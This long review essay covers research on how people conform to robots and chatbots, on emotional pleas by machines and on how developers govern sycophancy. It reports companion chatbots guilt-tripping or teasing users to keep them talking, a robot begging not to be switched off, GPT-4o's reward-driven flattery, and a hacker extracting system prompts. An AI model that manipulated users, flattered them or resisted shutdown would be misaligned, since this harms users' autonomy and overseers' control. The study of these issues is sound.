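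The online experiment compared three machines: the same humanoid on a screen, a device with cameras that spoke the same words, and a device that looked like the second but, after a spoken introduction, only displayed its verdict as text. The humanoid and the talking device thanked people who changed their minds and repeated their objection to people who did not. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking device and 65.1% with the text display.

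Holbrook and colleagues conclude that human-like interaction modestly increases trust, but the evidence is thin. Each machine disagreed with participants roughly 830 to 880 times, and a gap of three or four percentage points on that many answers could be due to chance. The statistically significant result they report compares people's reactions to disagreement with their reactions to agreement, so it does not establish that participants yielded more often to the talking machines when they disagreed.

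The humanoid's manner may have affected people's feelings more than their answers. Those who held firm lost 10.6 points of confidence against the humanoid and 7.1 against the text display. Those who gave way gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text display. Some people may have gone along with the humanoid to avoid contradicting it again, without believing it, but the researchers did not ask about this.

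Most of the influence was probably informational. People who considered the robot more intelligent gave way more often, and online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. But they gave these ratings after the mission, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

### A wrong answer to a familiar problem

Participants in the drone task could rely only on a brief memory. The Swedish students in the geometry experiment by González-Oliveras and colleagues had recently learned and practised the rule that an angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at its edge that spans the same arc.

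Each of the 22 students worked alone with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask. The robot cooperated on two easier parts of the problem. In the third, students had to find an angle Y from an angle a. The correct answer was Y = 2a, but the robot claimed that Y = 4a. All but one student had already given evidence of knowing the correct solution, and the other did so during the argument that followed.

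If a student did not agree at once, the robot offered up to six arguments. It claimed, for example, that *Y* looked four times as large as *a*, or that the student also had to count a neighbouring angle. Some of its statements were true, which made the false conclusion more plausible. Finally, the robot asked the student to choose between the two solutions. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared list.

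Eight students (36%) kept to the correct answer. Of the 11 who gave way during the argument, eight had shown some agreement by the robot's second challenge. The table compares these 11 with the students who resisted, using measurements taken before the disagreement. The first three rows are scores from 0 to 1.

| | Resisted (8 students) | Persuaded during the argument (11 students) |
|---|---|---|
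| Belief in own mathematical ability | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Frequent use of AI assistants | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Preference for human-like robots | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Share of time spent looking at the task | 92% | 81% |

The students who resisted also took longer to answer the robot's first objection, 3.7 seconds on average compared with 2.2. They then gave longer answers and more counter-arguments, so many of them were probably thinking the problem through during the delay rather than doubting their answer.

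These differences are large but uncertain, because they come from 19 students in one class, nearly all boys, and the researchers examined many possible predictors. González-Oliveras and colleagues present the differences as hypotheses for later research. The measure of AI use is also crude, a single question about which assistants students often used.

The study does not show how many students privately accepted the wrong answer. Two experimenters were in the room, and some students may have agreed just to end the argument. At the start, the students who would give way and those who would resist had the same average trust in the robot's mathematics. Straight after the task, trust had risen among those who gave way and fallen among those who resisted, but about ten minutes later the gap had narrowed. Three students claimed there had been no disagreement. The researchers suspect that students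 were temporarily justifying their choice. A similar problem on paper the next day would have been a better test of what they believed.

### Disagreement with and without reasons

Most people gave way to the drone robot even though it didn't explain its verdict. In the geometry experiment, three of the 22 students gave way when the robot first objected without giving a reason, and 11 of the remaining 19 did so after it gave an argument.

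The robot's reasons may not account for those 11, because the argument also involved repetition and more time under pressure. Some of the robot's lines only restated its position or asked students to defend theirs. No group heard a robot repeat its answer six times without giving reasons, so the effect of argument can't be separated from that of persistence.

A machine's explanation may matter more when people have reasons for their own answer. A student who knows a theorem needs to be told why it does not give the expected answer, but someone who only half remembers a symbol has little basis for rejecting a confident verdict. This would fit both experiments, and perhaps also the finding by Krügel and colleagues that justifying advice on a moral dilemma made no detectable difference. But the experiments also differed in their participants, robots and stakes, so this interpretation remains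 a guess.

A user who hears only "I don't agree" can judge the objection only by how reliable the machine seems, but one who hears an argument can look for mistakes in it. Checking the argument protects people only if they can find the mistakes, and a plausible argument may mislead those who can't.

On political questions, a chatbot that disagrees without giving reasons should have little influence, because its disagreement is poor evidence about whose values are right. A chatbot's arguments can still change people's minds. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked with chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views, and the participants' positions became less polarised in both experiments.

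### Liking a machine and learning from it

People tend to prefer a machine that agrees with them. In an experiment reported in *Bytes of a Feather* (Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked with AI assistants that took different positions. They preferred assistants that shared their opinions and rated them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people wanted to keep using a chatbot that took their side.

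However, ratings of persuasiveness don't measure how much people changed their minds. Someone who already agrees with an assistant may call it persuasive because its arguments sound right, even though their view has little room to shift towards the assistant's. Hruschka and Appel's chatbots changed people's views by opposing them. A company that judged its assistant only by user ratings could therefore overlook the conversations that most changed what people thought.

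People may also mistake disagreement for bias. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which participants regarded the chatbots that challenged them as biased. This gives users an easy reason to dismiss an objection without considering it. They may be right to dismiss it if someone has instructed the chatbot to disagree whatever they say, as researchers often do.

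### When giving way is sensible

The drone robot answered at random, and the geometry robot always defended a mistake. Giving way to either made people less accurate, but it might be a good habit with a machine that is usually right.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person is right with probability p, a machine is right with probability q, and they make mistakes independently. If they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is:

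P(machine right) = (1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

When a person and a machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right than wrong if its accuracy, q, is greater than the person's, p. A person who wants the right answer should therefore side with whichever of the two is more accurate. In the laboratory drone experiment, p was about 0.72 and q was 0.5, so the robot had only a 28% chance of being right when the two disagreed, and participants should have ignored it.

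The participants had little chance of discovering this. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with them on about eight of the 12 rounds, and the random robot agreed on six. Few people would notice that difference, particularly if they did not know their own accuracy. Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, which fairly describes the outcome. It is less clear that the participants reasoned badly, because the experimenters had introduced the robot as a partner that would help them.

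In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had forty Swedish secondary school students judge eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits. The students answered, heard a robot's answer and four arguments for it, and answered again. The robot was right on six statements and wrong on two, and it gave equally detailed arguments for its right and wrong answers.

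Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and gave way in 117 of those cases (84%). They gave way in 83 of the 94 cases where the robot was right and 34 of the 45 where it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Following the robot helped students overall. The reported counts imply that 60% of their first answers were correct, compared with 75% of their final ones. But the robot also scored 75%, so students would have done equally well by copying it every time. They kept their own answer over the robot's 22 times, and were right to do so 11 times. If they had switched only when the robot was right, they would have scored 89%. The robot's arguments evidently did not help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

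The average also obscures the harm on the two statements where the robot was wrong, on which students' correct answers fell from 45 out of 80 to 11. Students' ability, estimated mainly from an earlier test, did not predict how often they gave way. Those with more experience of language models followed the robot more often, especially when it was wrong, which is consistent with the geometry experiment. They may have learned from using AI that it is usually right about school subjects, and applied this to a robot scripted to make mistakes.

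How sure a person should be of an answer depends on the question as well as on their general ability. If a student is 95% sure of an answer and a machine that is right 90% of the time on such questions disagrees, there is a 32% chance that the machine is right, so the student should keep the answer. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the chance is 84%, and the student should switch to the machine's answer. Experiments that script a machine to be wrong cannot show whether people who yield are following a bad rule for when to defer or a good rule that failed on that occasion.

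A machine could reduce conformity by showing when it is unsure. On four of the circuit statements, González-Oliveras and colleagues varied the robot's wording, speech and facial expressions to make it seem certain, neutral or uncertain. Students who disagreed with it gave way 94% of the time when it seemed certain (17 of 18 cases), 83% when neutral (19 of 23) and 71% when uncertain (10 of 14). The effect depends on very few students, although the difference between certain and uncertain was statistically significant.

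The robot was right on all four of those statements, so expressing doubt only discouraged students from adopting correct answers. Expressed uncertainty is useful when it reflects how likely the machine is to be wrong. The results also suggest such warnings would be a weak safeguard, since most students followed the robot even when it sounded unsure.

Sometimes people can check the answer instead of deciding whom to trust. Nobody in the drone task could look at the symbol again, but the geometry students had the diagram in front of them and knew the theorem, so the sensible response to the robot's objection was to work through the problem again. The students who resisted may have been doing this when they paused before replying and kept looking at the task.

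## Expressed hopes, feelings and urging

A machine that disagrees with someone offers an answer that may be right. A machine can also press for a choice by expressing hopes or feelings. But if a companion chatbot tells a user who is about to log off, "I hope you will stay", the user learns nothing about whether staying is a good idea.

A stated hope is only an expression of preference. An emotional appeal, such as "I'll be lonely if you go", implies that the machine's feelings depend on what the user does, so leaving seems to cause harm. Repeated urging means asking again after a refusal, with or without mentioning feelings. Real messages often combine these, which makes it hard to tell which part had the effect.

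An expressed hope can also provide some evidence. If a doctor says they hope a patient will take a medicine, the patient can infer that the doctor expects it to work. Someone who thinks a chatbot wants what is best for them may interpret its hopes the same way, in which case its influence would be informational.

### Tests of a stated hope

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a chatbot's stated hope while keeping its information the same, so the evidence on this cue is indirect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) kept an AI's investment recommendation and evidence constant for 240 people, but it varied how much the AI adapted its style and arguments to the user, not whether the AI expressed a hope.

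In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label images with a chatbot that was right on the first 12 and wrong on the last eight. The chatbot then blamed its mistakes on overheating, dust and long hours. It gave half the participants a factual explanation and the other half one that expressed sadness and self-blame. Willingness to help the chatbot in future averaged 4.11 on a five-point scale with the emotional version and 3.76 with the factual one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The study measured willingness with a single question about intentions, and the chatbot expressed feelings about its own troubles, not about a choice the user was making.

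*It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2019) is the closest test of a stated wish. In it, 200 people estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar after two small robots had suggested different numbers. The robots used ten persuasive strategies between them. According to the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, where the researchers worked, the emotional strategy had a robot say the sentence in the title with its hands clutched to its chest. In the logical one, the robot said that its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans. Saunderson had expected the logical strategy to be more effective, but the emotional one did slightly better.

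*Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2022) followed this up by pairing a robot that used emotion or logic with one that behaved neutrally. The emotional strategy had significantly more influence than the logical or neutral one. A robot's happiness is irrelevant to the number of beans in a jar, so this is good evidence that an expressed wish can change an answer without adding any information.

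The effect may not extend far beyond guessing the number of jelly beans. The participants had two conflicting guesses and little reason to prefer either, so even a slight wish to please could decide which one they chose. Some also said "aww" at the robot's gesture, which a chatbot could not make.

People may be less willing to please a machine when doing so costs them money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. But the chatbot's role was to advise, and one that pleaded for the charity might have had more effect.

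### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested a robot's plea not to be switched off. The 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's scripted lines. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

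For 43 of the participants, the robot responded, "Please do not switch me off!", and said it was scared that it would stay dark. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) whose robot said nothing. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from 13 to 42 percentage points.

Most people switched the robot off anyway, but those who had heard the objection hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others. Among those who heard it, the average was 14.4 seconds if the robot had previously been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had joked and talked about itself. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people found an outburst harder to make sense of when the robot had shown no feelings before. If so, some of the delay was due to surprise rather than reluctance.

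The 14 people who left the robot on gave their reasons, some more than one. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection.

These answers suggest that compassion mattered more than the robot's opinion of the participant. The robot's earlier friendliness did not significantly change how many people left it on. The plea may also have worked partly by giving people new information, since someone who had never considered whether a robot could be afraid had now heard one say that it was.

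Participants lost nothing by granting the request, and nobody insisted that they refuse it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone did insist, and the result was very different. Bartneck and colleagues restaged one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks. In Milgram's original, the shocks were fake and the student was an actor who eventually begged to stop, and 40% of participants went up to the maximum. When the student was a robot, every participant did, although many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for it. A machine's distress seems to do little to stop people from following a person's orders.

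### A coach that asks for more practice

Milgram's experimenter had a set of prompts for participants who wanted to stop. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, gave similar prompts to a coach. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles and could move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they tried, the coach urged them to keep practising. It began with "Please continue with practice" and ended by saying that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth attempt ended the session without a test.

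The coach was a person, a Nao or a Roomba. The researchers had disguised the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, with a plastic shell and a camera. A second experiment, with cadets at the US Air Force Academy, added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The table shows how long people practised, and how many images they examined, between their first and fifth attempts to move on.

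| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes, 86 images | 27.6 minutes, 121 images |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes, 28 images | 8.8 minutes, 29 images |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes, 32 images | 11.4 minutes, 42 images |
| Baxter | not used | 7.8 minutes, 33 images |

When a robot urged them to continue, people practised for up to 11 more minutes on average, roughly doubling the nine minutes or so they had already done. Their accuracy didn't drop, so they were still making an effort. But people continued for two to three and a half times as long when a human coach urged them.

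Looking human made no detectable difference among the robots, since the Nao did no better than a vacuum cleaner with the same synthetic voice. Having the coach in the room had at most a weak effect. Civilians practised for 15.6 minutes with a coach beside them and 11.7 minutes with one on a live video screen, but the difference was significant only after the analysis accounted for how long each person had practised before the first prompt.

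It is unclear how much of the extra practice the robots caused, because Haring and colleagues had no comparison group whose attempts to move on met with silence or a neutral message. Some people might have kept practising anyway. In the second prompt, the robots also told participants that their performance "could be improved", which is a reason to practise. The later prompts are better examples of urging without a reason, because in them the robots conceded that performance was already adequate. The study reports only the total time, so it can't show which prompts worked.

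The gap between people and robots is also uncertain. Haring and colleagues excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour, and these may have been among the most compliant. In the second experiment, the human coach was a fourth-year cadet, while most of the volunteer pool were in their first year. Some of her influence may have come from seniority, which none of the robots had.

### Companion chatbots and goodbyes

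Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of real chatbot conversations, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

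The researchers then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) used at least one tactic the researchers considered manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none in 200 replies.

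Not all of these replies expressed a feeling. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye. Those implying that the chatbot would suffer made up 21% of manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of criteria for evaluating assistants, also separates "guilt language" from cliffhangers that withhold information.

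De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
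| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The increase of "up to 14×" in the article's summary seems to refer to the number of messages after the reply that promised one more thing. That reply kept people about six times as long as the friendly goodbye. The reply closest to a stated wish was the weakest of the five, adding 26 seconds and less than one message.

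Even that may overstate how much an expressed need matters. Unlike a friendly goodbye, which closes a conversation, a plea gives the other person something to answer. A neutral question, such as what the user was having for dinner, might also have added half a minute, but the experiment didn't test one.

Participants then rated how guilty, curious, angry and entertained they had felt just after the reply. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear one more thing. Anger helped explain why they wrote more after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with short, irritated responses. The plea seems to have made people less curious, which weakened its effect. These explanations rest on correlations between feelings and behaviour, so they are less certain than the effects themselves.

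Politeness probably mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which people had written at least one more message. After the plea, 54% of people replied politely, 21% objected and 2% showed curiosity. One person reassured Jessie with "You take care of yourself too", and another joked that Jessie was about to stop existing. Across all the tactics, 75% said again that they were leaving, so much of what the study counts as engagement was people trying to finish saying goodbye.

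Guilt may matter more to people who have used a companion for months. De Freitas and colleagues had expected it to be weak in a single short chat, since it usually arises in close relationships. In another experiment, they found that promising one more thing worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation. But that reply relies on curiosity, and ten more minutes is too short to form a relationship, so the result is little evidence of how pleas affect long-term users.

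Pleading can also put people off. When 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and imagined being the user, those who saw the plea rated their intention to stop using the app at 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. Those who saw the promise of one more thing rated it at 43, which was not significantly different from the rating for the neutral reply.

### Conformity, obedience or politeness

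Most of these effects are not strictly conformity, because the machine gave no answer and did nothing that people could copy. They are closer to compliance, which *A Matter of Height* (2025) defines as doing what someone asks while free to refuse. This is a broader idea than public compliance. Obedience is following the orders of someone in authority. Politeness may change only what people say, not what they decide.

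The jelly bean game is the clearest case of conformity, since people moved their answers towards a robot's. Their motive may not have been normative influence, because someone who wants to make a cute robot happy may not care what it thinks of them. The same applies to the students who left the Nao on because they felt sorry for it.

The coach experiments were modelled on research into obedience, but the results give little sign that people obeyed the robots as authorities. Cadets, who are trained to follow orders, practised about as long at a robot's urging as civilians did. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes a more direct test by Saunderson, in which a humanoid robot called Pepper suggested answers in tests of attention and memory. People changed their answers more when Pepper was a fellow participant than when it ran the experiment. Saunderson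 and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have felt it threatened their autonomy.

A robot may have even less authority outside an experiment. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* cites a study by Mizumaru and colleagues in which a robot told people off for walking while looking at their phones, and many ignored it.

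Many replies to Jessie are best described as polite. Politeness can still affect what people do, because each polite reply gives the chatbot another chance to hold their attention. An experimenter could test whether people were replying out of politeness by telling half of them that the chatbot would not see anything they wrote after the farewell. Anyone in that group who was replying only to be polite would then have no reason to continue.

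Only the coach experiments compared a machine's request with a person's, and the person had far more influence. Research on human requests suggests that machines might gain influence by asking for a small favour first. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises a classic experiment in which 156 housewives received a large request. Of those with no earlier contact, 22% agreed, compared with only 28% of those who had first got to know the experimenter and 53% of those who had first carried out a small request. Chatting with the Nao or Jessie beforehand also made little difference, but neither had asked for a small favour first.

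Chatbots can influence people more than humans do when both give reasons. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had significantly less effect. The task differs too much from practising with radar images for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a chatbot influences people more by arguing than by pleading.

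## What assistants should and should not do

The companies that train chatbots have some control over how often the chatbots praise, object or plead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a constitution for the same purpose. The models sometimes fail to behave as intended. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes rules for behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months, and that its current models do not yet fully follow them.

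### What the developers have published

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, as reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Human agency, the value most relevant to conformity, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

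In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in hard cases.

The October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced, gives more detail on how such values apply to conversation. OpenAI (2025) prohibited the assistant from steering users towards any agenda of its own. Steering could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, or emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. The assistant also had to avoid pursuing revenue. If a user with little money asked about upgrading from the free plan, it was supposed to compare the plans and mention that the free one might be enough.

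OpenAI's rule on sycophancy is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question or which side they take. OpenAI also ruled out white lies. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The assistant may offer sympathy and advice on rebuilding trust, but may not say it is sure she will forgive him.

That version included a new rule on "real-world ties", which covered emotional appeals. The assistant could comfort a lonely user but could not tell them "talking to you makes me so happy". In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on four commitments. These include putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encouraging offline relationships. In August 2026, OpenAI further clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model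 Release Notes*.

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, neither users nor developers building products on its models could override the rules on revenue and real-world ties. They could override the defaults of honesty, objectivity and avoiding sycophancy, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that this requirement keeps any change of factual stance "transparent and legible".

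That is true for whoever gives the instruction, but the person using the product may never see the instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user asks what it believes, and the approved reply argues against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. It has promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise does not cover every company that builds on its models.

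Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training, and *Claude's Constitution* calls itself the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive or manipulate, and a section covers preserving "epistemic autonomy", people's ability to reason for themselves.

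In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because judgement can adapt to new situations. It accepts that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks strict rules make the most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation.

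One undeserved compliment does little harm. But if a model's training rewarded it for pleasing people, its judgement about flattery may be unreliable. This is an argument for at least a few firm rules that outsiders can test.

Anthropic has also developed a scheme to grade how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. On the scale for beliefs, sycophancy ranks between giving accurate information with suitable humility and confirming a delusion. The scheme counts the user's attachment, dependence and vulnerability as making the harm worse. Most of the experiments on praise and pleading averaged the responses of ordinary adults after one short conversation, so they provide little evidence about users who are attached, dependent or vulnerable.

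### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

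OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. During one stage of training, a model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

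OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for a reply is:

Reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user approval

Suppose a candid reply has a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the main score has the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.64. If approval's weight rises to 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two replies tie at a weight of 0.4. The change in weight alone favors flattery, since users' tastes and the main scores stay the same and nobody has asked the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

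OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

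Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy. The training, however, rewarded something else. Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's standing instructions from before and after the withdrawal, and had found changes in wording that might have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation focuses on training, but its emergency fix shows that the instructions had some effect.

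The case is good evidence that a company can unintentionally change a conversational cue for millions of people, but weaker evidence that users prefer flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so people in the trial may have liked it for other reasons. Naveed and Fain's participants rated more sycophantic chatbots no higher than the ordinary one. OpenAI's account also includes no data on whether the update changed anyone's decisions.

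Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if users in trials liked it. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. The tests cover as many of its rules as possible with a few examples each, so they could easily miss a gradual change in how often a model takes the user's side. Detecting such a change would require running many ordinary requests for advice on each new version.

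### Rules for praise, disagreement, hopes and consensus

**Praise.** The evidence favours a rule that requires an assistant to mention the main facts against a user's plan, rather than one that forbids undeserved compliments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted changes in people's choices better than compliments did, although Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* warns that "flattery changes the user".

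In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply praises the poem at length, but it also suggests an improvement and mentions the syllables. OpenAI rejects another warm reply because it leaves the syllables out.

OpenAI's rule that the facts should not depend on the user's opinion is also easy to test. A researcher can ask the same question as a supporter of an idea, as an opponent and with no stated view, then compare the facts in the answers. No good evidence supports a stricter rule requiring equal numbers of arguments on each side. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot argued mostly for the user's side but did not entrench people's choices.

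Assistants may need an extra rule for personal quarrels, because they hear only one side. The rule could require them to ask how the other person might see the dispute before judging who was right. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support, but they compared defending the user with condemning the user, so the effect of simply asking about the other person is unknown.

**Disagreement.** An assistant that never objects cannot catch anyone's mistakes, so a rule should cover how it objects. The rule could require the assistant to give a reason and say honestly how confident it is, and forbid it from repeating an objection the user has already considered. OpenAI came close to this in its October 2025 rules, which it wrote so that the assistant would push back politely and respect the user's final decision.

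People in the drone experiments often gave way to a robot that disagreed at random, which is strong evidence of the problem such a rule is meant to solve. The evidence for each remedy is weaker. In the experiment on electric circuits, the robot's reasons did not help students spot its mistakes, and the evidence that they were more cautious when the robot showed doubt comes from very few people. The effect of repetition alone is unknown, but limiting it would do little harm, because a user learns nothing from hearing the same objection again.

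OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes when an assistant is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking discourages assistants from adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, which could lead users to reject correct ones.

A rule could stop assistants from expressing wishes about what a user chooses while still allowing ordinary kindness, such as "I hope you feel better soon." It would exclude "I hope you'll stay," which implies that leaving would disappoint the assistant. The only direct support for this distinction comes from a robot's plea about jelly beans and a companion chatbot's plea that briefly delayed people's departure. The rule is still reasonable because an assistant can usually give any information contained in a wish as a fact instead.

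The evidence is better for a rule against teasing people with information. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest after a reply that promised "one more thing". According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". It gave no figures for how common such phrases had been or how much the update reduced them. Users would lose nothing from a ban, because an assistant can give the extra fact or leave it out.

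**Apparent consensus.** A product that presents several assistants could be required to disclose whether the assistants run on the same model, and to keep them from praising one another's arguments. The rule's premise is well supported. Kohli found that nine language models were worth about two independent votes, and people in several experiments followed a unanimous panel more readily than a divided one. It is less certain that disclosure would help. Some of Lee and Lee's participants resisted chatbots that seemed to be coordinating, which suggests that people would use the information, but the study did not test disclosure.

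A single assistant can also create an impression of consensus by writing that most experts agree. When that is true, banning the statement would hide relevant evidence. OpenAI's standard was that an assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and provide citations where appropriate. Citations let users check a claim of consensus, which they can't do with a vague reference to experts.

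### Designing the interface

Whatever the assistant says, its interface could help protect people from conformity by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's. This greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's line task, where people could see the correct answer. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered first, and on the income task they still usually switched when all their AI advisers disagreed with them. Answering first seems to help people who know the answer but are reluctant to say it more than it helps people who are guessing.

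Asking users for their answer first also has a disadvantage with chatbots, because a model that knows the user's answer can agree with it. A step meant to reduce conformity could therefore increase sycophancy. The interface could avoid this by saving the user's answer and withholding it from the model until the model has given its own. Stored memories of the user's opinions might also need to be withheld, since OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

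When a team of AI agents produces one recommendation, the interface could also show any objections and the reasons for them. This would have helped in the medical cases where agents dropped a correct diagnosis during discussion and the final report did not mention that diagnosis.

However, visible disagreement makes people less likely to follow advice, whether good or bad. In the income task, a single dissenter roughly halved the rate at which people gave up a wrong answer for the majority's correct one. An interface should therefore show real disagreement, but not add an artificial objector to every panel. Real disagreement is more useful with a reason, so that the user can judge whether the dissenter noticed something the others missed.

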